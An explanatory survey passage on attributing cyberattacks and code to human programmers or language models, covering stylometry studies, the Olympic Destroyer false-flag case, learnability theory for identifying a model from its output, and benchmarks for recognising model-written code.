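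For each target, a classifier was trained on the first 90% of attacks and then used to identify the senders of the rest. Its only inputs were how often each byte and each processor instruction appeared. It was right 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing among the 19 possible attackers. Many of its mistakes came from copying, because a team hit by a new exploit could capture it and use it against others within minutes. Just under 35% of the distinct attacks were used against the same target by more than one team. Nunes and colleagues call this deception, but it differs from planting a clue to frame somebody because the copying team mainly wanted an exploit that worked.

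The researchers then used an argumentation system, similar to those in the previous section, to shorten the list of suspects before the classifier chose. If only one team had sent an exploit before, that team stayed on the list. If several had, one rule favoured the most frequent user, and another compared the time since the exploit's last appearance with how quickly each team usually copied exploits. The first version of the system cut the list from 19 teams to about six, and accuracy rose to 50%.

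The best version reached 62% with a longer list of about seven or eight teams. It added teams whose usual timing fitted the attack, even if they had never used that exploit before. The true sender was on this list 78% of the time, up from 66% in the first version. In the other 22% of cases, the classifier could not choose the right team because the rules had already removed it. An investigator who uses a plausible rule about behaviour to rule out suspects early also risks excluding the true attacker.

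Even 62% is probably optimistic for a real investigation, because all the suspects in the test were known and the classifier had a large set of correctly labelled attacks from the same few days. The freight company has neither advantage. Attacks that had not appeared in the training data made up almost 20% of the test, and the first version got more than 80% of those wrong.

### Recognising programmers by their style

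The freight company's investigators also have a script. If a person wrote it, stylometry, which identifies authors from measurable habits, might find that person even without evidence about servers or working hours. The best-known test is in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015). It used C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which thousands of people solved the same problems, so a classifier could not recognise contestants by what their programs did.

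The researchers converted each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements fit inside one another. The tree shows habits such as nesting many conditions or writing long chains of assignments. Combining these with word choices and layout gave about 120,000 features, of which the researchers kept the 928 most useful. Only 1% of those concerned layout, so an attacker who just reformatted a script would leave most of its style intact.

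The classifier learned from eight files per programmer, averaging 70 lines each. It matched 98% of files to the right programmer in a group of 250 and about 93% or 94% in a group of 1,600, where guessing would have been right about once in 1,600 attempts. The larger collection contained 14,400 files, according to *De-anonymizing Programmers*, the abstract of a conference talk on the same research.

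Attackers often leave behind only a compiled program, which a computer can run but which has lost its comments and most of its names. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether such programs still reveal who wrote them. The study used decompilers, tools that reconstruct an approximate version of the original code, to look for programmers' habits. Accuracy was 96% among 100 contestants and 83% among 600. Stripping out the remaining names, or letting the compiler rearrange the code to run faster, reduced accuracy only modestly.

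The method was less accurate on ordinary software. Among 50 programmers with projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, accuracy was 65%, partly because people reuse code that others wrote. Caliskan and colleagues also tested four members of Nulled.IO, a hacker forum, who had linked to their own programs in private messages. The method correctly identified the three with enough samples and recognised that the fourth person's program belonged to none of them, but four people are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers also assumed that the investigator knew which compiler and settings the programmer had used, and they did not test encrypted programs or programs by several authors, both of which are common among malware.

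In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth (2026) trained CodeBERT, a neural network for analysing code, on contest entries and on university coursework. In both cases, they tested it on tasks it had not seen the programmer solve.

| Programs | Possible authors | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, most active entrants | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.10% |
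| Contest 2022, ten programs each | 636 | 27.9% | 0.16% |
| Contest 2018, ten programs each | 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
| Students, fixed exercises | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Students, projects they designed | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

CodeBERT is partly responsible for the weak results. The 2015 method had done far better among 1,600 contestants with nine files each than CodeBERT did among 1,000 with ten. The students had also submitted only about three programs each. But neither point explains the whole gap between contestants and students, because Yemets and Horváth report a similar pattern with several other kinds of neural network. In one comparison, going from five programs per contestant to 13 raised accuracy from 53.5% to 93.7%, while going from five files per student to 15 raised it only from 4.3% to 7.8%.

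Coursework can be hard to attribute because students are still forming their habits, and many start from the same examples and templates. Some also copy or get help, so the named student may not have written the work. Still, in a Python course with 500 students, the best network was right 37% of the time. Among attackers, a developer who has maintained the same custom malware for years is probably closer to the regular contest programmers. A criminal who edits a public script may look more like a student working from a template, and most of the style in the file may be somebody else's.

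Recent work uses language models to identify who wrote a program. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, without training them for the task. Samples from 500 candidates would not fit into one request, so the researchers ran a tournament. The model compared the unknown program with samples from up to 12 candidates at a time, and the closest match from each group went through to the next round. This narrowed the 500 candidates to 42, then four, then one.

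Given one code sample from each author, GPT-4o identified the right programmer among 500 C++ programmers 66% of the time, and Gemini 65%. Among 686 Java programmers, GPT-4o was right 68.7% of the time and Gemini 50%. Each search cost about $1.50 to $1.60. The programs came from GitHub, where an author's files may belong to the same project, so shared names and subject matter may have helped the models. Even so, a method that needs one sample is much more practical for investigators than one that needs eight or more.

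Choi and colleagues asked the models whether two programs had the same author, after software had rewritten one of them to hide its author's style or imitate someone else's. Accuracy fell from about 89% for both models on ordinary pairs to between 53.5% and 65.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Warning GPT-4o that the code might be disguised raised its best score to 70%.

The models also tended to name a candidate even when the true author was not on the list. In one Java test with three candidates, GPT-4o named the right author in 99 of 100 cases when that person was listed. When the author was not listed, it still named one of the three in 86 of 100 cases, and Gemini did so in 33. Current models may do better on both tests. A closed-set test would have recorded only the 99% result and missed these false attributions. The tournament has the same limitation because it always ends with a name.

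### Olympic Destroyer

None of these tests included a skilled attacker trying to incriminate a particular group, as happened at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' network, including the Wi-Fi and the official website, and some visitors could not print their tickets.

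The code contained clues pointing to several possible culprits. The component that destroyed files resembled one from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Intezer, a company that compares malware code, found that the code also shared fragments with Chinese groups' tools. The strongest clue was in the Rich header, a little-known block of data that Microsoft's development tools insert into Windows programs to record which versions of the tools built them. Kaspersky found that the header in the file-destroying component was identical to one in a Lazarus program and matched no other file in its collection. Its researchers at first concluded that Lazarus was responsible.

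The researchers went back to the header because the motive and other details of the attack did not fit Lazarus. The header listed development tools from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only a much later version of those tools would have added. The header could not have come from building that program, so somebody must have copied it from the Lazarus file. Within weeks, US officials told the *Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had carried out the attack and tried to make it look like North Korea's work. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

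A match on a rare clue such as this header can be much weaker evidence than it seems, because the clue can be forged. If two unrelated programs would have identical headers by accident once in a million cases, and forgery were impossible, the match would favour Lazarus by a million to one. But if there is even a 1% chance that another attacker would forge the header, the likelihood ratio falls to about 100. The ratio can never be greater than 1 divided by the chance of a forgery, however rare accidental matches are. Copying a header takes little effort, and an attacker who knows that investigators treat it as nearly unique has a good reason to do it.

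Kaspersky exposed this forgery because the forger made a technical mistake. If the forger had copied the header from a program built with the right tools, that contradiction would not have existed, and the attribution to Lazarus would have been harder to dismiss.

### How often published attributions are wrong

A security company that attributes an attack "with high confidence" rarely publishes how often such judgements have been right, and customers can't work out an error rate from the finished report alone. *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a critique of the industry, argues that customers usually can't find out how a company reached an assessment or how the placement of its sensors may have biased it. *Coordinating uncertainty in the political economy of cyber threat intelligence* (2025), a study based on historical research and observation of analysts' work, describes how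 analysts deal with several kinds of uncertainty as they turn digital traces into products for sale.

Checking whether a company's confidence in its attributions matches its accuracy would require a list of past attributions, the probability the company gave each at the time, and later evidence of who was responsible. It would also take many cases. If later evidence settled 20 attributions that the company had made with 90% confidence, and 18 of them (exactly 90%) were correct, its true accuracy could still plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

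The settled cases are also unlikely to be typical, because governments put most effort into prominent attackers. An indictment is only an accusation, and prosecutors may have relied on the same evidence as the company. If so, a mistake made by both would count as a success in the company's record.

Simulations and contests do allow such a check, and they show that confidence scores can be unreliable. Weinberg's system, ARCANE, gave its top suspect an average probability of 13.7% but was right 30.7% of the time, so its probabilities were much too low. A method can also give useful confidence scores on one kind of evidence and useless ones on another. When Yemets and Horváth considered only the networks' most confident answers, accuracy was close to perfect on contest programs but too low to be useful on the students' fixed exercises.

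## What theory says about identifying a model from its output

Tests like those on contest programmers show how well particular methods work, but they can't show whether a better method is possible. A proof can settle that question, and Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle offer one for language models in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024). In the version published in *PLOS Complex Systems* in 2026, Cebrian and colleagues write that attributing output to a specific model in realistic settings is "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". The proof is sound, but it depends on an unusual assumption about how investigators obtain the output.

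### Learning a language from examples

The framework comes from a 1967 paper by E. M. Gold on learning a language from examples alone. A language here is a set of strings, or sequences of characters. The learner has a list of possible languages and sees strings from one of them, one at a time. The strings can come in any order, as long as every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a language. If the guesses are all correct from some point on, the learner has identified the language in the limit. The learner may never know that it has reached this point. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to directions to turn right at the last intersection, which are little help to a driver who doesn't know which one is last.

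Cebrian and colleagues treat everything a model can write as its language. In the freight company's case, each candidate model would have its own language, and the investigators would read unlimited output from whichever model wrote the script.

The main difficulty is that a guess can be too broad. Suppose the list includes a language made up of all strings of the letter x, however long, and also, for every number, a language whose strings have at most that many x's. The learner has so far seen strings of up to 40 x's. If the learner guesses the unlimited language and the true one stops at 40, no later string will contradict the guess. But a learner who always guesses the smallest language that fits will be wrong forever if the true language is the unlimited one.

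In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that learning is possible exactly when each language on the list has a tell-tale set, a finite set of its strings that rules out every smaller language contained in it. Once the learner has seen the whole set, it can safely guess that language. The true language can't be a smaller one inside the guessed one, so if the guess is wrong, a string that doesn't fit will eventually appear. The unlimited language of x's has no tell-tale set, because any finite sample of it also fits one of the limited languages.

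Cebrian and colleagues apply this to four kinds of candidate set:

| Number of candidates | Deterministic models | Probabilistic models |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Not identifiable in general | Not identifiable in general |
| Finite | Always identifiable | Not always identifiable |

"Deterministic" here means that the theory covers only which strings a model can produce, not how often it produces them. A model can still give different answers to the same question.

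With infinitely many candidates, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on extra data) can recreate the problem of the x's. Cebrian and colleagues imagine somebody fine-tuning a model on a finite set of strings until it can produce only those strings. For any sample an investigator might collect, there would then be a narrow model that fits it as well as the broad one does. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because deterministic models are a special case of probabilistic ones. With finitely many deterministic candidates, though, tell-tale sets always exist. For each rival whose language is smaller than a given model's and lies inside it, the model's tell-tale set includes one string that the model can produce but the rival can't.

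The one favourable case is not much use in practice, because real models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek have practically the same set of possible outputs. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. Cebrian and colleagues point out that models differ more in what they tend to say than in what they can say. This also makes their fine-tuning example unrealistic, since ordinary fine-tuning makes some strings much less likely but not impossible. The finite probabilistic case is therefore the relevant one for an investigator with a list of suspected models.

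### Two models that write only x's

The proof for that case uses two imaginary models. Both can write a string of x's of any length, and both favour short strings, but they differ in how often the length is odd or even:

| String of n x's | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if n is odd | 3/4 × 1/2ⁿ | 5/4 × 1/2ⁿ |
| Probability if n is even | 3/2 × 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ |
| Total for all odd lengths | 1/2 | 5/6 |
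| Total for all even lengths | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Gold's rules let an adversary choose the order of the strings. Here the adversary presents one x, then two, then three, and so on. Either model could have produced every string, and the sequence is the same whichever model is the source. Whatever the learner concludes will be wrong for one of the two models, no matter how many strings it sees. Using frequencies would mislead the learner when the second model is the source, because half the strings in the sequence have odd lengths, which matches the first model.

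The result is completely different if the strings arrive as the source produces them, each drawn at random with the probabilities in the table. An even length is three times as probable under the first model as under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 3. An odd length multiplies them by 0.6. It is easier to work with natural logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition: an even length adds 1.10 and an odd length subtracts 0.51. If the first model is the source, the two are equally common, and the average gain per string is

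½ × 1.10 − ½ × 0.51 ≈ 0.29

Odds of 100:1 correspond to 4.6 on this scale, so about 16 strings are enough on average. If the second model is the source, the average gain is 0.24 per string, and about 19 strings are needed.

Even after 16 strings from the first model, the evidence would point to the second by chance about 10% of the time. This error rate would fall to about 0.3% after 50 strings and about 0.01% after 100.

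Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling changes the problem and that an observer might then detect the difference in frequencies. But they also describe their setting as the most favourable one for defenders, and conclude that if attribution fails there, it will surely fail in practice. That doesn't follow, because their setting gives the investigator unlimited output but also lets an adversary control its order. In this example, the adversary's control hurts the investigator more than the unlimited output helps, so sixteen random strings are more useful than an infinite number chosen by the adversary.

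Vitányi and Chater proved that a learner who sees independent random draws will almost surely identify the right probability distribution in the limit, even from an infinite list of candidates, as long as a computer can generate the list and calculate each candidate's probabilities. They argue that negative results like Gold's often depend on unnatural sequences designed to mislead the learner. However, their theorem doesn't specify how many samples an investigator needs, and no method can distinguish two models with identical output distributions.

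### What a real attacker controls

Real attackers have some control over what investigators find. They write the prompts, throw away scripts that don't work and edit the rest. In the example of the x's, an attacker could destroy all the evidence of which model was used by deleting every string with an even length, because the remaining odd-length strings have the same distribution under both models. An investigator who didn't know about the deletions would count each remaining string as evidence for the second model. After 16 strings, the investigator would put the odds at about 3,500 to 1 in favour of the second model, even if the first had written them all.

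To do this on purpose, an attacker has to know which features distinguish the candidate models and remove all of them. Most attackers probably select output simply because they want a script that runs. This selection also distorts the sample, but investigators can partly correct for it by testing the candidate models' scripts in the same way and comparing only those that run.

Imitation could also make a model harder to identify. Cebrian and colleagues imagine attackers and defenders reproducing each other's output until nobody can show which model wrote what. They cite a theorem from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which shows that a learner can keep producing new, valid strings from an unknown language without ever identifying the language. But the theorem only requires strings that the other model could have written. The imitator need not produce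 them as often as that model would, so a test that uses probabilities might still detect the imitation.

### Thirty thousand candidates

Cebrian and colleagues also argue that there are too many candidates to check. They used Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford catalogue, which gave them 359 models and 112 datasets as of January 2025. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so they counted one possible variant for each combination of an open model and a dataset:

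N = C + O × (1 + D)

C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of datasets. The 1 stands for each open model before fine-tuning. If 265 of the 359 models were open, for example, the total would be 94 + 265 × 113, or 30,039. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that the real total was over 30,000 by 2025, up from around ten in 2019. The curve they fitted to the counts doubles about every six months. If each open model can be fine-tuned on up to three datasets at once, the total approaches ten million.

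Most of these variants are possible combinations that nobody has made. Recent growth may also have been slower than the fitted curve indicates. The paper's rounded totals are 10,000 for 2023 and a little over 30,000 for 2025, which would mean the total doubled about every 15 months.

Even at face value, the number of candidates is a modest obstacle, because the evidence needed grows only with its logarithm. With equal priors for all 30,000 candidates, the odds against the true source start at about 30,000 to 1, and bringing them to even takes 10.3 units of log evidence, the natural logarithm of 30,000. Each doubling of the candidate set adds only 0.7 units. If every rival differed from the source as much as the two models of x's differ from each other, about 35 strings would bring the odds to even, and another 16 would bring them to roughly 100 to 1 in the true source's favor. Ten years of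 doubling every six months would add about 14 units, or fewer than 50 strings. Equal priors probably also exaggerate the difficulty, since attackers are much more likely to use a popular model than an obscure variant.

The computing needed for a single case is not prohibitive either. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, could compare a text of 100,000 tokens with all known models in about 1.3 seconds. They optimistically assume one calculation per token for each of the models' combined 22 trillion parameters. On the same assumption, comparing the text with 30,000 variants of average size would take about two minutes. The paper's figure of 200 years is for checking everything that people in the United States generate with AI in a year, which no intrusion investigator needs to do. Access is a more practical problem, because outsiders can't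 run many of the closed models themselves.

### How much evidence a sample contains

A fine-tuned model that behaves almost exactly like its parent is a more serious obstacle than a long list. The average gain of 0.29 per string in the example is a case of a general measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of output x under the true source, and Q(x) is its probability under a rival. The sum covers every possible output. The result is the expected evidence per sample, and it is zero only if the two models have the same distribution. The number of samples an investigator needs is roughly

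n ≈ (log of the prior odds against the source + log of the target odds) / D

With 30,000 equally likely candidates and target odds of 100:1, the numerator is 10.3 + 4.6 = 14.9. Identifying the model then takes about 51 samples if D is 0.29 and about 5,000 if D is 0.003. Doubling the number of candidates increases the number of samples needed by less than 5%, whereas halving D, the difference between the models, doubles it.

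Each token in a text provides some evidence about its source, so a single long text can provide a lot. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) analyse a test that takes the negative logarithm of the probability a candidate model gave each token, given everything before it, and averages these values over the text. The true source should have the lowest average, and a rival's should be higher by about the per-token divergence between the two models. They prove that both kinds of error, attributing the text to the wrong model and missing the right one, become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer.

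Their proof assumes that the models differ by some minimum amount and that the investigator can obtain each candidate's token probabilities. Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't provide these, so an investigator would have to estimate them by asking the model to continue the text many times at every position. In the experiments by Radvand and colleagues, 1,000 samples per position usually worked almost as well as the exact probabilities.

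The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the freight company doesn't have. Its investigators could try many plausible prompts and average the results, but this is likely to blur the differences between models.

Comparing whole scripts without using token probabilities is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible scripts of 100 tokens, so an investigator who collected samples from a candidate model would almost never see the same script twice. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) concludes that the problem is intractable in general from samples alone. The paper instead sorts the samples by the probability the suspected model assigns them and compares the pattern with that of fresh samples from the model. This method distinguished several code-writing models well with about 2,000 samples, far more than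 the single script the freight company has.

### How close fine-tuned models are to their parents

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence between many pairs of open models in bits per byte of text, where a bit is the evidence needed to double the odds. The median was 2.2 for randomly chosen pairs, 0.95 for random pairs of the same type and 0.40 for a fine-tuned model and its parent. For versions of one model saved 1,000 steps apart late in training, it was 0.011.

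At 0.40 bits per byte, 17 bytes, or about three words, could in theory distinguish a typical fine-tuned model from its parent with odds of 100:1. An investigator should expect to need more text, because the calculation assumes knowledge of the exact probabilities and the full context. The figures are also approximations based on 10,000 fixed passages from a large text collection, and a model's own output is probably more predictable and so contains less evidence per byte. The relative sizes are more informative. Random pairs of models differ about five times as much as a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 200 times as much as two neighbouring versions from late in training. Fine-tuned models also vary widely in how much they differ from their parents, so the median is a poor guide to any particular one.

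How much further training changes a model's predictions depends heavily on the kind of training. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared one of Alibaba's Qwen models with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. For each token the trained versions produced while working on mathematics problems, the team calculated what the original model would have predicted. The predictions were almost the same at more than 83% of tokens for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, changed the predictions at many more tokens.

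Suppose two models differ at 2% of positions and each of those positions yields 0.1 units of log evidence on average. That is 0.002 per token, so reaching odds of 100:1 takes about 2,300 tokens, a fairly long script. If the models differ at 17% of positions, about 270 tokens are enough. Code may take more tokens than these figures suggest, because numerals, operators and other structural parts of mathematical expressions were among the tokens that changed least in the Qwen experiment, and scripts contain many similar tokens.

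*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extremely similar models can be told apart without the prompt. A model memorizes the last part of its training data slightly better than the rest, so the order of the data affects the resulting model. The test compared a model with two versions that had seen the same data in a different order during the final stage of training, and checked whether a text was more probable under the original than under the other two. For a model with seven billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur only about once in 700 tests if the text were unrelated to the original model. The results varied widely, partly because there were only two versions to compare against.

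Few investigators could repeat this, because it requires the original training data and enough computing power to retrain part of the model. A second method, which needed the data but no retraining, was far less sensitive. Its median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. In tests on very small models, the first method failed even with 32,000 tokens of text once the user had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as its original training run used.

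An intrusion may also involve several models, which makes each one harder to identify. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a service secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. If only a tenth of the answers come from the substitute, rather than all of them, an auditor needs about 10 times as many samples when the substitute's output is easy to recognise, and about 100 times as many when it isn't. An auditor can collect more samples by sending more requests, but the freight company's investigators can't get more output from the intruder's model. Their 3,000 commands are also not 3,000 independent samples, because each command depends on the results of earlier ones.

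### Certainty and probability

Cebrian and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to name the right model for every set of candidates and every selection of output an adversary could arrange. A court or regulator therefore can't, in general, be certain from the text alone which model produced it. Cebrian and colleagues recommend adding evidence in advance, such as watermarks (hidden signals in a model's output) and usage logs that others can audit.

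The theorem still allows investigators to assign probabilities to a short list of models, as they did for Heron, Kestrel and Osprey. These can be useful if the models differ enough and the investigators have a reasonable idea of how the attacker selected the output. When two candidates are too similar to separate, their combined probability may still be high. If the evidence gives 47% to an open-weight model, 45% to a fine-tuned version of it and 8% to everything else, the investigators can assign 92% to the model family, even though they can't tell which of the two wrote the script.

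## Laboratory tests on code written by models

Researchers can measure how much models differ by asking them to write thousands of programs and training a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. When a few models answered the same requests, the best classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, but in a broader test with 77 models, the best classifier's macro-F1 was only 0.33.

### Five models, then twenty

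*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on 300 templates for C programming tasks, such as sorting a list of a given length or sending a message to a given server. The researchers filled in the blanks to produce 4,000 tasks and had eight models each write a program for every task, which gave 32,000 programs. They trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest.

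The best classifier could tell which of five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3) had written a program 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It could also tell GPT-4.1 from its close relative GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy. Even when asked only to print one line of text, GPT-4o added two explanatory comments, while GPT-4.1 added none. The differences between the five models were not hard to find, since XGBoost reached 90.8% after less than a minute of training. DeepSeek was the hardest to recognise, with 723 of its 800 programs correctly identified.

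Each model answered about 13 versions of each template. If the researchers split the programs at random, nearly every program in the test had close variants in the training data, such as a program that sorts 70 numbers instead of 40. The classifier may therefore have learned how each model handles particular tasks, which would not help identify the model behind a script written for another purpose.

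An overlapping group of researchers, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, extended the test to 20 models. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 250 realistic server tasks, 50,000 programs in all. The researchers also ran the programs through tools that change the appearance of code without changing what it does. The accuracy of their own classifier was:

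| Version of the code | 5 GPT models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Names shortened | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Obfuscated, then partly restored | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |
| By guessing | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A slower training run apparently raised the accuracy among 20 models to 88.5%.

The models in the five-model column all came from OpenAI, which makes them harder to tell apart. BERT, an older general-purpose language network, identified the right model 90.2% of the time among those five and 97.9% of the time among five models from different companies. Most of its mistakes on the GPT models involved close variants, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

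Replacing the names in a program with short, meaningless ones lowered accuracy by only two to six percentage points, so the classifier must have used more than names. It may have used the way data passes from one variable to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical overlap in these patterns was 0.46 between two GPT-4o programs and 0.11 between a GPT-4o program and a GPT-5 program. Heavy obfuscation lowered accuracy when nobody reversed it. Tihanyi and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra length of the obfuscated programs, which probably exceeded what the classifiers could read at once.

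The researchers also tested the classifier on 500 new programs for tasks that were not in the training data, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier had learned the models' styles as well as their answers to particular tasks, although the new programs, like the earlier ones, were written for servers.

### Subtracting the task

Solving the same problem will lead two models to write similar code. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this similarity before identifying the model. They gave 2,869 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, to DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT. The models solved each problem in C, Go, Java and Python, once with comments and once without, which produced 91,804 usable programs. The researchers kept 228 of the problems out of training to use for the test.

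Their system, DCAN, works in four steps:

1. A network already trained on large amounts of code turns the program into a list of 768 numbers, h. These reflect both what the program does and how it does it.
2. A smaller network uses h to estimate t, the part that the task dictates.
3. DCAN subtracts one from the other: s = h − t.
4. A simple classifier names the model using only s.

The smaller network learns what to subtract from two penalties during training. DCAN incurs one whenever the classifier names the wrong model, and the other, with a weight of 0.2, whenever two programs for the same problem have different values of t. Keeping both penalties low should result in t containing what all solutions to a problem have in common and s containing what distinguishes the models.

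If h had two numbers instead of 768, a sorting program might be (6, 2) when Claude wrote it and (6, −1) when Qwen did. Ideally, t would be (6, 0) for both, leaving (0, 2) for Claude and (0, −1) for Qwen. A different problem might change the 6 to −3, but the remainders should stay about the same.

DCAN's average F1 was 92.9 out of 100 on programs without comments and 98.4 on programs with them. The researchers also tested it on a language that they had left out of training. Its accuracy in each case was:

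| Test | C | Go | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comments, language in training | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| No comments, language left out | 90.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 69.7% |
| Comments, language in training | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Comments, language left out | 94.9% | 96.7% | 90.3% | 93.5% |

The subtraction improved accuracy little. On Java programs without comments, a classifier that used h directly was right 92.65% of the time, compared with 93.17% for one that used s. The difference is about five programs out of 912, which could easily be chance. A classifier that used only t did no better than guessing, so the subtraction removed little or nothing that identified the model. But the classifier that used h could probably already ignore the parts that depended on the task. The high scores therefore support the claim that these four models write code differently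 more than the claim that subtracting the task helps.

Comments made a larger difference, especially for a language missing from the training data. When Python was left out of training, including comments raised accuracy from 69.7% to 93.5%, presumably because a model writes comments in similar English whatever the programming language. In the C test, removing comments reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%.

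The tidy comments in the freight company's script are therefore more useful than they first appeared. Most models write comments, but the wording and position may help to tell one model from another. In the study by Guo and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the fewest comments and was more likely to put them at the end of a line of code, while DeepSeek and Claude mostly put them on separate lines. The freight company's script still has its comments, which compilers and many tools that compress code remove.

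### Seventy-seven models

The broad test is *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which contains about two million programs in nine languages. People wrote some of them, and the rest involved 77 models from 11 families. In one of its three tasks, a classifier must sort programs into 12 classes, one for human code and one for each model family. The best classifier, a general-purpose language network called ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 32.8 out of 100, compared with 5.7 for random guessing.

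The average over all the classifiers was much lower, at 0.149 on the 0-to-1 scale for code from models in the training data. For code from new models in the same families, it was 0.046, about what guessing would give.

These averages are weak evidence of how well a good method could do. Orel and colleagues wanted to show that the benchmark was usable, not to build the best possible classifier, and several of their baselines were close to chance. CodeT5+, a network trained on code, scored 5.43, the same score it would have got by putting every program in the largest class. Yet a modified version of CodeT5+ was the best classifier in the C test. Its failure here was probably due more to how the researchers trained it than to a lack of differences between the families.

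An international contest, SemEval-2026 Task 13, gives a better idea of what tuned systems can do. Using closely related data, systems had to attribute code to one of ten model families or to a human, and the test included models absent from training. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a macro-F1 of 0.422, placing seventh of 34 teams. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came 13th with 0.396. The organisers' baseline scored 0.229 and guessing 0.091. Ispas and Nisioi nearly doubled the baseline's score, but their result was still far below those of the narrow tests.

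The first system Chauhan and Nur (2026) built for the contest, described in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, was right 88.4% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.086. People had written 88.4% of the training programs, so labelling every program "human" would have given almost exactly the same figures. When Chauhan and Nur gave more weight to the rare classes in training, accuracy on their validation data fell to 78.7%, but macro-F1 rose to 0.345, making the second system much more useful for identifying a model.

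### Why the results are so far apart

The number of classes can't be the main reason the AICD Bench task is difficult, although Orel and colleagues largely attribute the difficulty to it. AICD Bench has 12 classes, and the JavaScript classifier was right 86% of the time among 20 models.

The contents of each class probably matter more. The Llama class in AICD Bench includes models from several generations, ranging from one billion to 405 billion parameters. The classifier has to find features that their code shares and other families' code lacks, and there may not be many. In the JavaScript study, GPT-4o's code was closer to that of Google's Gemini than to that of its own successor, GPT-5, in how data moved between variables, with overlaps of 0.31 and 0.11 respectively.

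In AICD Bench, ModernBERT recognised 99.6% of human programs and 80.7% of programs from OpenAI's class, which contained only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Its average across the other ten families was 22%. It recognised only 7% of programs from DeepSeek, whose class ranged from small coding models to the large reasoning model R1. DeepSeek also seems to have been the hardest class for Ispas and Nisioi, with an F1 of at most 0.11, although they had more training examples for it than for some other families.

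When the exact model is uncertain, an investigator can sometimes name its family instead. This works well for an open-weight model and a fine-tuned version that still writes like it, but a family that spans several years and sizes may be no easier to recognise than its individual members. It may be better to treat each model as a separate candidate and then add up the probabilities within each family.

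The tests also differed in their tasks and prompts. In the narrow tests, every model received the same requests in the same format, so any consistent difference between their programs was likely to come from the models. Orel and colleagues combined several datasets in which models had followed different kinds of instructions. One model's code may differ more between two of these datasets than two models' code differs within the same dataset.

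In another of the benchmark's tasks, telling human code from AI code, the classifiers did worse on new kinds of program than on new languages. Their average macro-F1 was 0.63 when the test used the same languages and kind of program as training, 0.42 when the languages were new, and 0.20 when only the kind of program was new. A classifier trained on LeetCode solutions could fail in the same way on a script that breaks into a remote-login page, even if both are in Python.

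Models missing from the training data also appear to be a problem, given the fall from 0.149 to 0.046. That test was still easier than a real case in one respect, because every new model belonged to a family on the list. All of these tests were closed-set, so the five-model and 20-model classifiers would have named one of their candidates even for a program that a person wrote.

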